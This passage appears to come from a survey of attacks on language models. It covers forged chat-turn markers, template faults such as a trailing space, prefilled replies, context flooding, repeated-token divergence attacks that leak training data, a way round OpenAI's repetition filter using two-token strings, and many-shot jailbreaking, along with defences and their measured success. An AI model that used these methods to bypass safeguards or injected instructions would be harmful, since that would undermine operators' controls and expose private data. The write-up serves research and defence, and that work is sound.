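Δ was between 39 and 66 points on three of four model families, but only 8 on Qwen3-8B. When reasoning, Qwen3-8B could infer from the text alone that a new turn seemed to have begun. With its reasoning suppressed, Δ rose to 50.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the models followed a bare instruction 62% of the time and a misspelled marker 93% of the time, so a real marker could raise the rate only slightly. When the researchers added a sentence telling the model to treat the user's message as data, Llama 3.1 8B followed the bare instruction only 4.1% of the time. A forged turn with real markers still succeeded 98.3% of the time, and safe encoding, which leaves the turn without real markers, cut that to 50.0%. Real markers seem to matter most when a model would otherwise resist.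 Safe encoding is therefore worth using, but it is far from a complete fix.

### Why models trust imitation markers

Most training conversations give a model several consistent clues to who is speaking. A user's message follows a user marker and also reads like something a user would write. Tool results often come as structured data. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), when the style of a text conflicts with its marker, the model identifies the speaker by the style.

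Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, think a very small network could identify roles correctly by finding the most recent real marker and reading the role that follows it, but that training does little to favor this rule. On ordinary conversations, a model can do almost equally well by judging the style of the text or looking for anything that resembles a marker.

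To separate these shortcuts, Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a snippet had come from a tool. One version of the test used misleading content without false markers, and the other put false markers around random web text. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong in the first version but failed in the second, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. An attacker can combine misleading content with false markers. In simulated office and household tasks, such imitations made every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro carry out the attacker's task more than 95% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 72.5% of the time.

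Those tasks were harmless and came from the same pool as the user's own requests, so this measures impersonation rather than willingness to do damage. That may be why the result is compatible with the view of Anthropic's Boris Cherny, quoted in Willison (2026), that Claude Opus 5 is the company's "least prompt injectable model yet". On a set of tasks that included plainly malicious ones, Opus 5 complied with 28.6% when the user asked directly and 29.7% when the request came from a forged user message. It refused most of the tasks, but apparently because of their content rather than because it noticed the forgery.

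More training against one kind of imitation can fail to protect a model against the other. Edelman and colleagues built a toy model that at first relied on content. After training on misleading content, it resisted that attack but became vulnerable to false markers, which it had previously ignored. They saw a milder version of the problem in Qwen3.5-27B. Training it on misleading content barely helped against false markers, and training it on false markers didn't help at all against misleading content.

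Their own proposal relies on the serving software's record of where each piece of text came from. A simple classifier reads the model's internal activity and estimates which role the model has assigned to each token. If it classifies part of a web page as the user's words, the software raises an alarm. The researchers first tried asking the model who had written the text, but an injection could include an instruction to lie. The classifier still caught those injections. It can't catch an attack that involves no impersonation, such as a web page containing an undisguised request to the agent.

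### One space too many

A template can also fail without an attacker. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* reports that adding a space to the end of Vicuna's template undid its refusals, which the researchers discovered by accident during another experiment. They then gave eight open models 100 harmful requests each, with and without the extra space, and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. They also tested larger versions of three of the models.

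| Model | Normal template | One space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco 7B | 36% | 100% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon 7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT 7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 1% | 72% |
| Guanaco 13B | 12% | 93% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% |

The effect is large on Vicuna and Guanaco, clear on ChatGLM and Mistral, and small on MPT. Falcon answered most requests anyway. The researchers read 80 of the answers and agreed with the automatic label on 74.

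Their explanation starts with the tokenizer, which usually merges a space with the word that follows it because spaces are so common in English. A space on its own is therefore a fairly rare token. In 10,000 web documents, the token after a lone space was most often a number, so a lone space at the end of the template makes a number a likely start to the reply. A reply that starts with "1." is probably a list, and chatbots seldom write refusals as lists. The effect is much like that of the enthusiastic openings that Wei and colleagues required, except that here the prompt doesn't ask for a particular opening.

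The models' behaviour broadly fits this account. None of them began a reply with a number under the normal template, but many did once the space was added. On Vicuna, putting a space before or after the user's message instead had no effect, so an ordinary user can't trigger the fault by typing one. Triggering it requires access to the template or a mistake by an engineer. The researchers present the fault as a way to study models, not as a practical attack.

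Vicuna, Guanaco and Llama 2 use the same tokenizer, yet the space broke the first two completely and did not break Llama 2. The tokenizer makes the fault possible, but training determines whether it appears. Llama 2 starts every reply with a space, which suggests that its developers trained it on replies of that form. To test this, the researchers trained two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 examples, adding a space before each answer for only one copy. The attack succeeded 23% of the time on the copy trained with the added space and 99% of the time on the other. Punctuation marks still worked against the more resistant copy, so the training protected it against little more than the space itself.

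### Missing templates and borrowed replies

Larger departures from the template can also weaken refusals. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) observe that the model has to follow the template but the user doesn't. In one attack, they removed the markers altogether. In the other, they continued past the end of the user's message and wrote the first words of the assistant's reply.

Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 50.0% of requests without its chat template, up from zero with it. With a template designed by OpenAI, it did so for only 0.2%. Safety training had apparently taught Llama 3 to refuse in any conversation format, even an unfamiliar one. Vicuna refused less consistently, giving harmful answers to 40.4% of requests without a template and 37.9% with OpenAI's. The researchers couldn't try this attack on Gemini or Claude because their interfaces don't let callers remove the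 template.

Writing the start of the assistant's reply worked as an attack on all eight models tested. Starting the reply with a few agreeable words raised the rate of harmful answers from zero to 84.2% on Llama 3 and 24.2% on Claude 3 Opus. The attack leaves the chat template's markers intact, so it probably depends little on any particular token.

Jiang and colleagues largely repaired Vicuna by training it on examples of both attacks. The success rate of the agreeable-opening attack fell from 89.4% to 1.9%. Vicuna's score on a test of general helpfulness also fell, from 6.28 to 6.02 out of 10, which they consider a serious loss. The attacks used to test the retrained model were of the same kinds as those in the training examples, so Vicuna may have learned little more than to recognise those layouts.

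### Claude Opus 5 and the unfinished message

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, according to Willison's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026). Within days, users noticed that it continued some unfinished messages instead of replying to them. For example, a user who said a text would follow, but didn't include it, might get back an invented version of the text or a whole imaginary conversation. Some people suspected they were seeing other users' prompts, as *What Claude Saw Below* recounts.

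*I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) describes the most detailed test. The blogger had Claude send Opus 5 short, incomplete inputs 649 times through Amazon's Bedrock service and 720 times through Anthropic's own interface. A message of three hyphens, which makes a dividing line in the Markdown formatting language, could produce an essay, a short story or a technical specification. Replies to ten identical messages ranged from 17 to 4,867 tokens. Neither two hyphens, which mean nothing in Markdown, nor the HTML code for the same dividing line caused this problem.

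One experiment counts strongly against leaked prompts as the explanation. The blogger sent the opening lines of a blog file, ending in the word "post", and some replies started with "_id" or "_title", which extended that word into "post_id" or "post_title". A stranger's prompt would be unlikely to fit so neatly. The input had to look like part of a document to be continued this way. When an ordinary sentence broke off in the middle of a word, Opus 5 pointed out all 12 times that the message seemed incomplete.

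The operator's instructions made a large difference. Through Anthropic's interface with no system text, Opus 5 answered the three hyphens with a document in 7 to 10 of 12 attempts, depending on the settings. When told only that it was a helpful assistant, it still did so in 9 of 12. Letting it reason first didn't help without system text, but combining reasoning with the helpful-assistant instruction reduced the count to 1 of 12. When told that Claude was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, it produced no documents in 24 attempts.

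No forged marker was involved, and nothing suggests that the template was wrong. Most likely, Opus 5 relied partly on the content to determine whether the user had finished, and a document fragment influenced it more than the real end-of-turn marker. Attacks with imitation markers would exploit the same weakness, although nobody outside Anthropic has checked this explanation against the model's internal activity. The tokenizer doesn't seem to be responsible, since several quite different strings had the same effect and what they had in common was their role in Markdown.

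Other users had mixed results. In the forum thread *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, one reported a success rate of about 70%, while another failed more than 30 times on Anthropic's website but succeeded through the developer interface. One commenter said the trick had stopped working on the website, which would fit a change to the system text there.

People disagreed about whether the fault weakened safety. The blogger says "it's not a jailbreak" and gives two examples. Without any system text, Opus 5 had written a long dialogue arguing that removing a model's constraints does not liberate it, and it rejected an injected instruction to adopt a rebellious persona. Of the calls through Anthropic's interface, 10.7% ended in a refusal, including all 12 for one harmless title about a cartographer. A commenter in the forum thread claimed that the fault could make the model act against its guardrails, but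 gave no example. Neither side had compared harmful requests with and without a dangling document around them. The refusals show that some safeguards were still active, but safety training on conversations may cover poorly the case where a model processes a prompt as somebody else's text to complete, so the blogger's two examples are not enough to rule out a weakness.

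## Flooding a small context window, 2022–2024

Users of early chatbots could sometimes remove the operator's instructions without forging any markers, by making the conversation too long for a context window of about 4,000 tokens.

### When an application drops its own instructions

A model keeps nothing between requests, so the application sends the whole conversation again each time. When the conversation no longer fitted in the context window, applications commonly dropped the oldest message, which was usually the operator's instructions.

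Suppose a cooking website's chatbot has 200 tokens of instructions, including a rule to discuss only food. Each question takes 100 tokens and each answer 200. The application reserves 596 of the window's 4,096 tokens for the next answer, which leaves 3,500 for the input.

| Situation | Instructions | Earlier exchanges | New question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 exchanges | 200 | 3,000 | 100 | 3,300 |
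| After 11 exchanges | 200 | 3,300 | 100 | 3,600 (too long) |
| Application drops the oldest message | 0 | 3,300 | 100 | 3,400 |
| Application drops the oldest exchange instead | 200 | 3,000 | 100 | 3,300 |

If the instructions are gone and the twelfth question is about tax, the model will probably answer it, because nothing in its input limits it to food. A user who knew about the fault could skip the eleven exchanges and paste in 3,350 tokens of text.

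This is an error in the application, and training the model differently would not fix it. Developers can fix it by always keeping the instructions and dropping old exchanges instead. A larger window only postpones the problem, and today's agents can still lose an instruction when software summarises their history. Losing the operator's text does not remove the refusals that a model learned in safety training, because those are in its weights.

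A model can also receive its instructions in full and fail to follow them. The user can't distinguish this from instructions being cut off, because the cooking chatbot suddenly talks about tax in both cases, but the developer can by checking what the application sent. In the experiments described below, the whole prompt fitted into the context window.

### Carriage returns and backspaces

In April 2023, security engineers at Dropbox noticed that long runs of certain characters could make OpenAI's models ignore the preceding text. Breitenbach, Wood and colleagues (2023) published the first results that July in *Don't you (forget NLP)*. They asked GPT-3.5 to name the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and to give the meaning of life, and put control characters between the two questions. Control characters are codes that originally told a printer or screen what to do, such as the carriage return,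 which moves the cursor to the start of the line.

GPT-3.5 answered both questions when they were separated by one carriage return, but only the second when they were separated by 350. The engineers wondered whether the model was treating the carriage returns as a command to overwrite the line, so they tried backspaces, which should have a similar effect. But GPT-3.5 still answered both questions even with about 4,000 backspaces, nearly as many as its context window could hold.

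The "escaped" form of the backspace did work. A computer stores a backspace as a single byte, but programmers often write it as a backslash followed by the letter b. These two ordinary visible characters delete nothing unless a program interprets them. About 450 copies were enough to make GPT-3.5 drop the first question.

The comparison shows that the model wasn't acting on the backspaces as deletions, because the literal ones should then have worked at least as well. Length alone can't explain the result either, because each copy takes up about one token in both forms, so the prompt that failed was almost nine times as long as the one that succeeded. The result depended on which string the prompt repeated. This may be because the tokenizer gives the two forms different tokens, but they also differ as plain text, so the experiment doesn't settle whether a model that read single characters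 would behave differently.

Breitenbach and colleagues also tested a more realistic case. They used a template that instructed the model to answer only from the supplied text "Hello, this is a test." and to say it didn't know if the answer wasn't there. They then put escaped backspaces before the user's question. Asked to name a 1982 film about a computer program, GPT-3.5 correctly declined with 331 backspaces but answered "Tron" with 587. It took 2,379 to get an answer to the question about the meaning of life. At 3,831, the highest number tested, the model mostly stopped responding to the question. It produced the first 100 digits of π in one case and solved an unrelated combinatorics problem in another. Changing the template's wording didn't help.

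### How many copies it takes

In August, the engineers tested 926 strings to find the smallest number of copies of each that would make a model forget the first of two questions. The results are in Dropbox's public code repository *llm-security* (2023). For GPT-3.5, the strongest strings, including a space followed by the capital letter "I", needed only 124 copies. An obscure, invisible control character needed 152, a space followed by "a" 272, the carriage return 432 and the escaped backspace 544. The strong strings included both very common and very rare ones, so how common a string is does not explain the ranking.

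GPT-4 was more resistant than GPT-3.5. The July post had described the version with an 8,000-token window as resistant to the methods demonstrated there, but the August tests found strings that worked on that version. The space with "a" had to be repeated 1,984 times, about seven times as many as on GPT-3.5, although the two models share a tokenizer.

The attack needed 2,176 copies of the same string on the version of GPT-4 with a 32,000-token window. That would fill about a quarter of the smaller window but only 7% of the larger one, so the number of copies seems to matter much more than how full the window is. Unlike truncation, this kind of attack isn't prevented by a larger window, which may give the attacker room for more copies.

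By October 2023, the engineers had concluded that repeated tokens, not control characters as such, were the cause. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) reports one test that repeated the word "dog" 16,000 times between the two questions. With its leading space, the word is a single token. GPT-3.5 ignored the first question, answered that the meaning of life "is to be a good person", and repeated that sentence until it ran out of room.

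### The divergence attack

Another group found a related effect while working on something else. On 11 July 2023, Milad Nasr noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when a prompt asked it to say "poem" repeatedly. The group didn't realise until 31 July that some of the strange output was training data, according to their blog post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after a 90-day disclosure period.

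*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes a "divergence attack" on GPT-3.5 Turbo. When asked to repeat a single word forever, the model wrote it several hundred times and then drifted into unrelated text. Most of that text was nonsense, but some was copied exactly from web pages, poems, program code or a stranger's contact details. For $200 in fees, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest of which was over 4,000 characters from a website's terms of service. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal information.

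OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers had to show that the model had not invented the passages. They combined four public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte dataset and searched it for each output. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens, about 38 words, matched exactly. To set this threshold, they compared the older collections with later news articles, found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubled that figure.

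The dataset check probably misses many cases. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them, while the dataset contained only 70. The later conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 extracted passages for the same $200. The estimate that a richer attacker could extract about a gigabyte is much less certain, because it assumes that ChatGPT's memorised text would keep turning up at the rate seen in a much smaller open model.

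In ordinary tests, where the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo short random snippets from Wikipedia to continue, only 0.02% of the tokens it wrote belonged to memorised passages. The divergence attack raised that rate about 150-fold. The chat training had mostly hidden the memorised text without removing it. When given the beginning of a passage known to be memorised, the chat model completed it 3.5% of the time, while a related model without the chat training did so 75% of the time.

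### Why the word had to be one token

The attack never worked in these experiments with words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. The model either kept repeating them correctly or declined the task as unproductive. Nasr and colleagues measured the difference on the sibling model, whose token probabilities are available. After that model had written a one-token word 250 times, the probability that it would write the word again fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, the probability stayed above 99% even after several thousand repetitions.

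This is strong evidence that the tokenizer matters, because the two cases differ only in the number of tokens per word. The window matters little, since 250 tokens would fill only 6% of a 4,096-token window. The choice of word also made a large difference, as "company" produced over 164 times as much memorised text as "know", although both are single tokens.

The researchers suspected that a long repetition acts on the model like the end-of-document token in Carlini's accidental discovery with GPT-4, making it drop the conversation and start a new document. They partly tested this on the open model LLaMA 7B, which also diverges. As the repetitions went on, part of LLaMA's internal state at the repeated word became very similar to its state at the special token that opens every text.

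However, a model can diverge without leaking memorised text. All 12 open models tested for the 2025 paper diverged, but they hardly ever produced memorised text. LLaMA 65B did so in less than 0.14% of cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but the researchers could trace its output to only 23 training documents, at a cost of $113. They also extracted text from GPT-3.5 without using repetition, by paying OpenAI about $3 to fine-tune the model on 1,000 passages it had leaked earlier. After that, 16.9% of the tokens it wrote belonged to other memorised passages. So the tokenizer helps explain one way of extracting memorised text, but the model contains that text whichever method is used.

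### OpenAI's filters and the two-token attack

By the time the paper came out, OpenAI had begun to reject prompts with too many copies of a single token. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that ChatGPT had also started to flag requests to repeat a word forever as a possible breach of its rules. These measures were incomplete at first. Engadget reporters reproduced some of the findings after publication, according to the site's article *A 'silly' attack made ChatGPT reveal real phone numbers and email addresses*.

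The researchers had warned about this kind of repair in their blog post. A filter for repeated words blocks one exploit but doesn't fix the underlying vulnerabilities, which are that models memorise text and can diverge.

The filter checked for a single repeated token, so Breitenbach and Wood soon bypassed it by repeating two-token strings. On 8 January 2024, 2,048 copies of such a string made GPT-3.5 reproduce parts of the manual for jq, a tool for processing data files. On 9 January, 12,000 copies of another string made GPT-4 write out most of a passage from the Book of Genesis.

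Neither example would clearly pass Nasr and colleagues' test. The jq text matches the manual in four stretches of 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens. None reaches the required 50 in a row, though two are well above the 25 that might occur by chance. The Bible passage was close to a 2016 translation but not identical, and the result was not always repeatable. Breitenbach and Wood couldn't get the same wording by asking GPT-4 to quote the verse in every translation it knew. OpenAI confirmed that both cases were leaks of training data, which is better evidence than the matches.

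The success with two tokens came from a different set-up than the earlier finding that only single tokens work, so the two results may not conflict. Nasr and colleagues mostly had the model write the repetitions, while Breitenbach and Wood put thousands of copies into the prompt and picked odd combinations of tokens. When they only asked GPT-4 to repeat an ordinary two-word phrase forever, it did so for more than 10,700 tokens without diverging, as the earlier results would predict.

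That eight-token prompt exposed a different weakness. It kept OpenAI's servers busy until the connection timed out after ten minutes, and the engineers estimated that the full answer might have taken thirty. An attacker could use such prompts to run up costs or slow the service for others.

Breitenbach and Wood reported their findings on 24 January. By 29 January, OpenAI's filter also blocked repeated strings of several tokens, and its servers stopped very long requests with an error message. OpenAI did not classify the slow requests as a bug. It let the two engineers publish on 19 March, before the 90 days it had requested were over.

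The filters did not end all divergence. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash could still diverge, while GPT-5-mini kept repeating the word. The researchers did not try to extract training data from either model.

### Attention sinks

A more detailed explanation came from research on how models distribute attention. Models of this kind process text in layers, and in most layers each token collects information from itself and the tokens before it. The result for token *i* is a weighted average

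*z*ᵢ = Σ *α*ᵢⱼ · *v*ⱼ, summed over all *j* ≤ *i*, with Σ *α*ᵢⱼ = 1

where *v*ⱼ is the information that token *j* offers and *α*ᵢⱼ is the attention it receives. Because the weights must add up to 1, a token that needs nothing from the earlier text still has to put its attention somewhere. Models learn to put it on the first token, which contributes very little to the average. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and models need it to write fluently.

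Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, worked out how Llama 2 recognises the first token. Parts of its first attention layer give more weight to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, and this leaves a recognisable mark. In the next stage, one or two "sink neurons" respond to the mark by adding very large values to the token's internal state, and those values attract attention in later layers.

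Repetition defeats this check. If a token is preceded by a thousand copies of itself, looking at the others yields the same information as looking at itself, so it gets much the same mark as a first token. Suppose attention were spread evenly and 100 tokens of instructions came before the copies. The instructions would receive half the attention after 100 copies, 10% after 900 and 1% after 9,900. Yona and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a model with one layer, the difference between the last of *n* copies and the same token standing alone is at most

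2 · *r* · *k* · *e*^*δ* / *n*

where *k* is the number of tokens before the copies, *r* the size of the largest *v*, and *δ* a constant that limits how unevenly the model can spread its attention. Doubling the number of copies halves the bound. With more layers, the difference still shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

The researchers confirmed the role of the sink neurons by switching them off, which removed most of the abnormal values. Creating the false sinks took about 450 copies in the first LLaMA, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in a Mistral model and 4,000 in Llama 3. Four thousand copies would barely have fitted into a window of 4,096 tokens. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) later reported that repeated tokens made every position in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM look like a sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) tested four models and found that the first token lost most of the extra attention it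 normally receives when all the tokens were the same, but kept most of it in less uniform sequences.

Yona and colleagues also wrote a patch that holds a sink neuron at its normal level for every token after the first. In their examples, the patched model kept repeating the word as asked. Across five standard tests and three models, the patch changed scores by −1.83 to +0.97 percentage points, which the researchers consider negligible.

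### What the sinks explain

Attention sinks explain why the repeated unit has to be a token, why models differ so much in the number of copies they tolerate, and why text before the copies loses influence. They also make the failure of the literal backspaces less surprising, because some tokens in Llama 2 never formed sinks however often the researchers repeated them. The same may be true of the backspace in GPT-3.5, but only OpenAI has the weights needed to check.

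The proof concerns the last copy in a run, but Dropbox's prompts continued with a question after the copies. Thousands of false sinks could plausibly draw that question's attention away from the earlier text, though Yona and colleagues didn't test this case. The method of marking the first token was also specific to Llama 2, although the other models had sink neurons too.

The proof doesn't cover strings of two alternating tokens either. In these strings, each token can attend to a different one, which would explain why Nasr and colleagues saw no divergence with longer words. Yona and colleagues discovered another reason Dropbox's two-token strings may have worked. In Llama 2, many tokens fall into groups, each handled by a different part of the first layer, and tokens from the same group can create sinks without any exact repetition. If OpenAI's models have similar groups, only some pairs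 of tokens would work. A filter that checks only for repeated text would also miss prompts built from such groups, although the researchers did not measure how often these prompts succeed.

The largest gap in this explanation is why training data leaks. A false sink can explain why a model stops doing its task, but not why it then outputs a memorised web page, or why repeating "company" leaks so much more of this data than repeating "know". Yona and colleagues say this mechanism remains unclear. Their example of a leak, from the open model Pythia, paraphrases a page about 3D printing, so it would not have counted as memorised under the 50-token rule.

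## Many-shot jailbreaking and other long-context attacks, 2024–2026

A long prompt can make a model lose track of its instructions, and it can also supply hundreds of examples for the model to copy. In April 2024, Anil and colleagues showed that such examples can override safety training. They called the attack many-shot jailbreaking and told other developers about it before publishing.

### A forged conversation

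The attacker writes a fake conversation in which a user asks many forbidden questions and the assistant answers them all. The attacker then adds the real request at the end and sends the whole text as one message. As a harmless example, suppose an operator has told a chatbot never to discuss cheese. A user could paste in 200 invented exchanges in which the chatbot recommends cheeses, followed by a new question about cheddar.

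Earlier researchers had tried jailbreaking models with a handful of examples. Anil and colleagues had a helpful-only model write hundreds of examples, then shuffled them and formatted them as a dialogue. The basic version of the attack required API access, because ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert invented turns into a conversation.

Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0. Some prompts asked for harmful help, such as with deception or illegal goods. Others asked yes-or-no personality questions that test for traits such as psychopathy. A third kind asked innocent questions after examples in which the assistant insulted the user. Five examples had no effect, while 256 worked consistently but not every time. With 205 examples, 61% of the requests about deception succeeded. The success rate for harmful requests was still rising at prompt lengths of nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality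 questions, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

The attack needs a large window. If 256 examples take up nearly 70,000 tokens, they average about 270 each, so a 4,096-token window would hold only 15. The yes-or-no questions are shorter, so more of them would fit.

The dialogue doesn't have to copy the model's chat template. Swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer" seemed to make the attack slightly more effective, possibly because safety training hadn't covered those formats. Over the course of the examples, the model's internal representation of the unfamiliar labels became more like that of the real ones.

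The choice of topics mattered more. For requests about deception, examples only about discrimination failed, but a mixture from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. Other jailbreaks could strengthen the attack. Requiring an agreeable opening, as Wei and colleagues had done, raised success at every length. A GCG suffix helped a great deal with no examples and much less with many. Anil and colleagues suspect that a suffix loses its effect when the added examples change its position in the prompt.

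### The power law

Success rates reveal little about an attack that nearly always fails, so Anil and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to particular harmful answers. It follows the same kind of law as ordinary learning from examples:

−E[log *P*(harmful answer | *n* examples)] = *C* · *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

E is the average over many requests. As with harmless tasks, *n* is the number of examples, *C* the starting level, *α* the speed of learning and *K* the floor.

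Suppose, for illustration, that *C* is 4, *α* is 0.5, *K* is zero, and the harmful answer is the single word "yes". With one example, the answer's negative log-probability is 4, so its probability is *e*^(−4), or about 2%. With 16 examples, the negative log-probability falls to 4/√16 = 1 and the probability rises to 37%. With 256, the probability is 78%. If *K* were 1, the probability could never exceed 37%, however many examples were added.

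When *K* is zero, the curve is a straight line with slope −*α* on a chart with logarithmic axes. Researchers can fit the line using a modest number of examples, then extend it to estimate how many a successful attack would need. Converting the result into a success rate makes sense only for very short answers, because a full paragraph is one of many possible wordings and its exact probability stays tiny even if the model is certain to comply in some form.

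Anil and colleagues also compared Claude 2.0 models of different sizes. The larger models had larger exponents, meaning they picked up the bad behaviour from fewer examples.

### What harmless tasks suggest about the cause

Anil and colleagues take the shared power law as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking is just in-context learning applied to harmful examples. If so, developers may find it hard to block the attack without making the model worse at learning useful tasks from a prompt. The researchers also found power laws in two simplified versions of "induction heads", parts of a model that look for an earlier passage like the current one and copy what came next.

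Similar curves don't prove a common cause, because quite different formulas can fit the same data. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, started from the idea that a model is uncertain about what kind of text it is continuing and treats each example as evidence. In simplified form:

odds after *n* examples = odds before · *r*^*n*

These are the odds that the assistant in the text is harmful, and *r* is how many times more likely each example is if the assistant is harmful than if it isn't. If the odds start at one in a million and *r* is 2, twenty examples make them roughly even. If safety training lowered the starting odds by another factor of a thousand, the attacker would need only ten more examples to reach the same point.

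In tests on small models trained on artificial data, the full Bayesian formula and the power law fitted complete curves about equally well. When the researchers fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula's average error was 4.9%, against 6.2% for the power law. They then compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They concluded that this training made harmful behaviour less likely at the start, but no harder to bring back with examples.

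### Why fine-tuning only delayed the attack

Anil and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion by tracking *C* and *α* during safety training. Supervised training and reinforcement learning both raised *C* but left *α* roughly unchanged. The researchers then trained models on the attack itself, demonstrating or rewarding harmless replies to prompts with up to ten harmful examples. This also raised *C* without reducing *α*.

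The reason this only delays the attack follows from the formula. If *K* is zero and the attack starts to work once the left side falls to some value *v*, the attacker needs

*n* = (*C* / *v*)^(1/*α*)

examples. With *α* at 0.5, doubling *C* means that the attacker needs four times as many. The table extends the invented example from above.

| Examples in the prompt | Before training | *C* doubled to 8 | *α* cut to 0.1 |
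|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 37% | 14% | 4.8% |
| 64 | 61% | 37% | 7.1% |
| 256 | 78% | 61% | 10% |

Doubling *C* helps a lot when the prompt contains a single example, but most of the benefit is gone by 256 examples. Anil and colleagues accept that a high *C* might be enough to protect a model with a limited context window. However, combining the attack with another jailbreak can lower *C* again. A small enough window would prevent the attack altogether, but it would also rule out the long inputs that users want.

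Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a more hopeful result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. Panickssery had also worked on the original study. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and attacks containing up to 49 harmful answers or 65 insults. After training, adding more bad examples to the prompt no longer made the harmful answer more likely on three of their four test sets. With 48 bad examples in the prompt, jailbreaks practically disappeared. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than before and could still learn ordinary tasks from examples.

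The length of the training attacks may explain the disagreement. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to 10 examples and tested with up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery tested only lengths covered in training. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that, on the remaining test set, the attack would start to work again at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They treat this as too long to fit because they give Llama 3.1's context window as 8,192 tokens. The model accepts up to 128,000, so the prompt would fit.

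### Warnings, classifiers and longer attacks

Changing the prompt worked better than fine-tuning in Anil and colleagues' tests. Adding a warning about jailbreaks before and after the user's text reduced the success rate on deception requests with 205 examples from 61% to 2%. Putting examples of refusals before the prompt reduced it only to 54%. The 2% figure is for one category of requests on one model, and the researchers had not yet measured how the warnings affected ordinary use.

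Another defence deletes the real user and assistant markers from the input, which forces the attacker to invent labels. Ackerman and Panickssery found that this alone stopped the 48-example attack on three of their four test sets. On Claude 2.0, invented labels had slightly helped the attacker, so how well this defence works seems to depend on the model.

An input classifier should easily detect the plain attack, because the prompt openly contains hundreds of harmful answers. *Rapid Response* (2024) reports that such classifiers cut the attack's success rate to zero, although a modified version got past one of them.

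*PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) strengthens the attack without adding examples. In its forged dialogues, the user thanks the assistant for complying, and the assistant sometimes refuses at first but gives in after a complaint. A program also chooses the mixture of topics. With 64 examples, these changes raised the success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 45% to 74% on AdvBench, the set of 520 harmful requests from Zou and colleagues. A request counted as a success if any of three attempts worked.

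The measured success rate again depends heavily on the judge. On Qwen 2.5 7B with 64 examples, 81% of the requests got an answer without a refusal phrase, but Llama Guard 3 classified only 13% of them as successful. The model had often written something harmless that was loosely related to the request.

More examples didn't always help the attack either. On Llama 3.1 8B, its success rate fell from 74% with 64 examples to 58% with 128. Ma and colleagues suggest that small models may make poor use of very long prompts, or that safety training aimed at long attacks had some effect. They also measured the attention from each example to the earlier ones in a 32-example prompt. It rose at first but levelled off after about 24 examples, which may also help explain the limited gains.

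The researchers then tested several defences on 50 of the requests. The table shows success rates for the strengthened attack.

| Defence | 8 examples | 64 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 74% | 62% |
| Perplexity filter | 18% | 74% | 62% |
| Re-split tokens | 18% | 74% | 78% |
| Reminder to follow safety rules | 4% | 72% | 70% |
| Example of a refusal at the start | 6% | 72% | 60% |

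The perplexity filter caught nothing, because the forged dialogue is readable text. Re-splitting didn't weaken the attack at any length, which is good evidence that the attack doesn't depend on particular tokens. The reminder and the refusal example helped against 8 bad examples but hardly at all against 64. Both came near the beginning of the input, before the attack, whereas the warning that worked so well for Anil and colleagues also appeared at the end.

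### SafeEnd and learning during the forward pass

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested how the position of a refusal example affects many-shot attacks. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds one fixed example of a harmful request and a refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, many-shot prompts succeeded 63.5% of the time with no defence, 58.0% with the refusal example at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle of the attacker's examples, and 4.2% with it at the end, after the attacker's real request.

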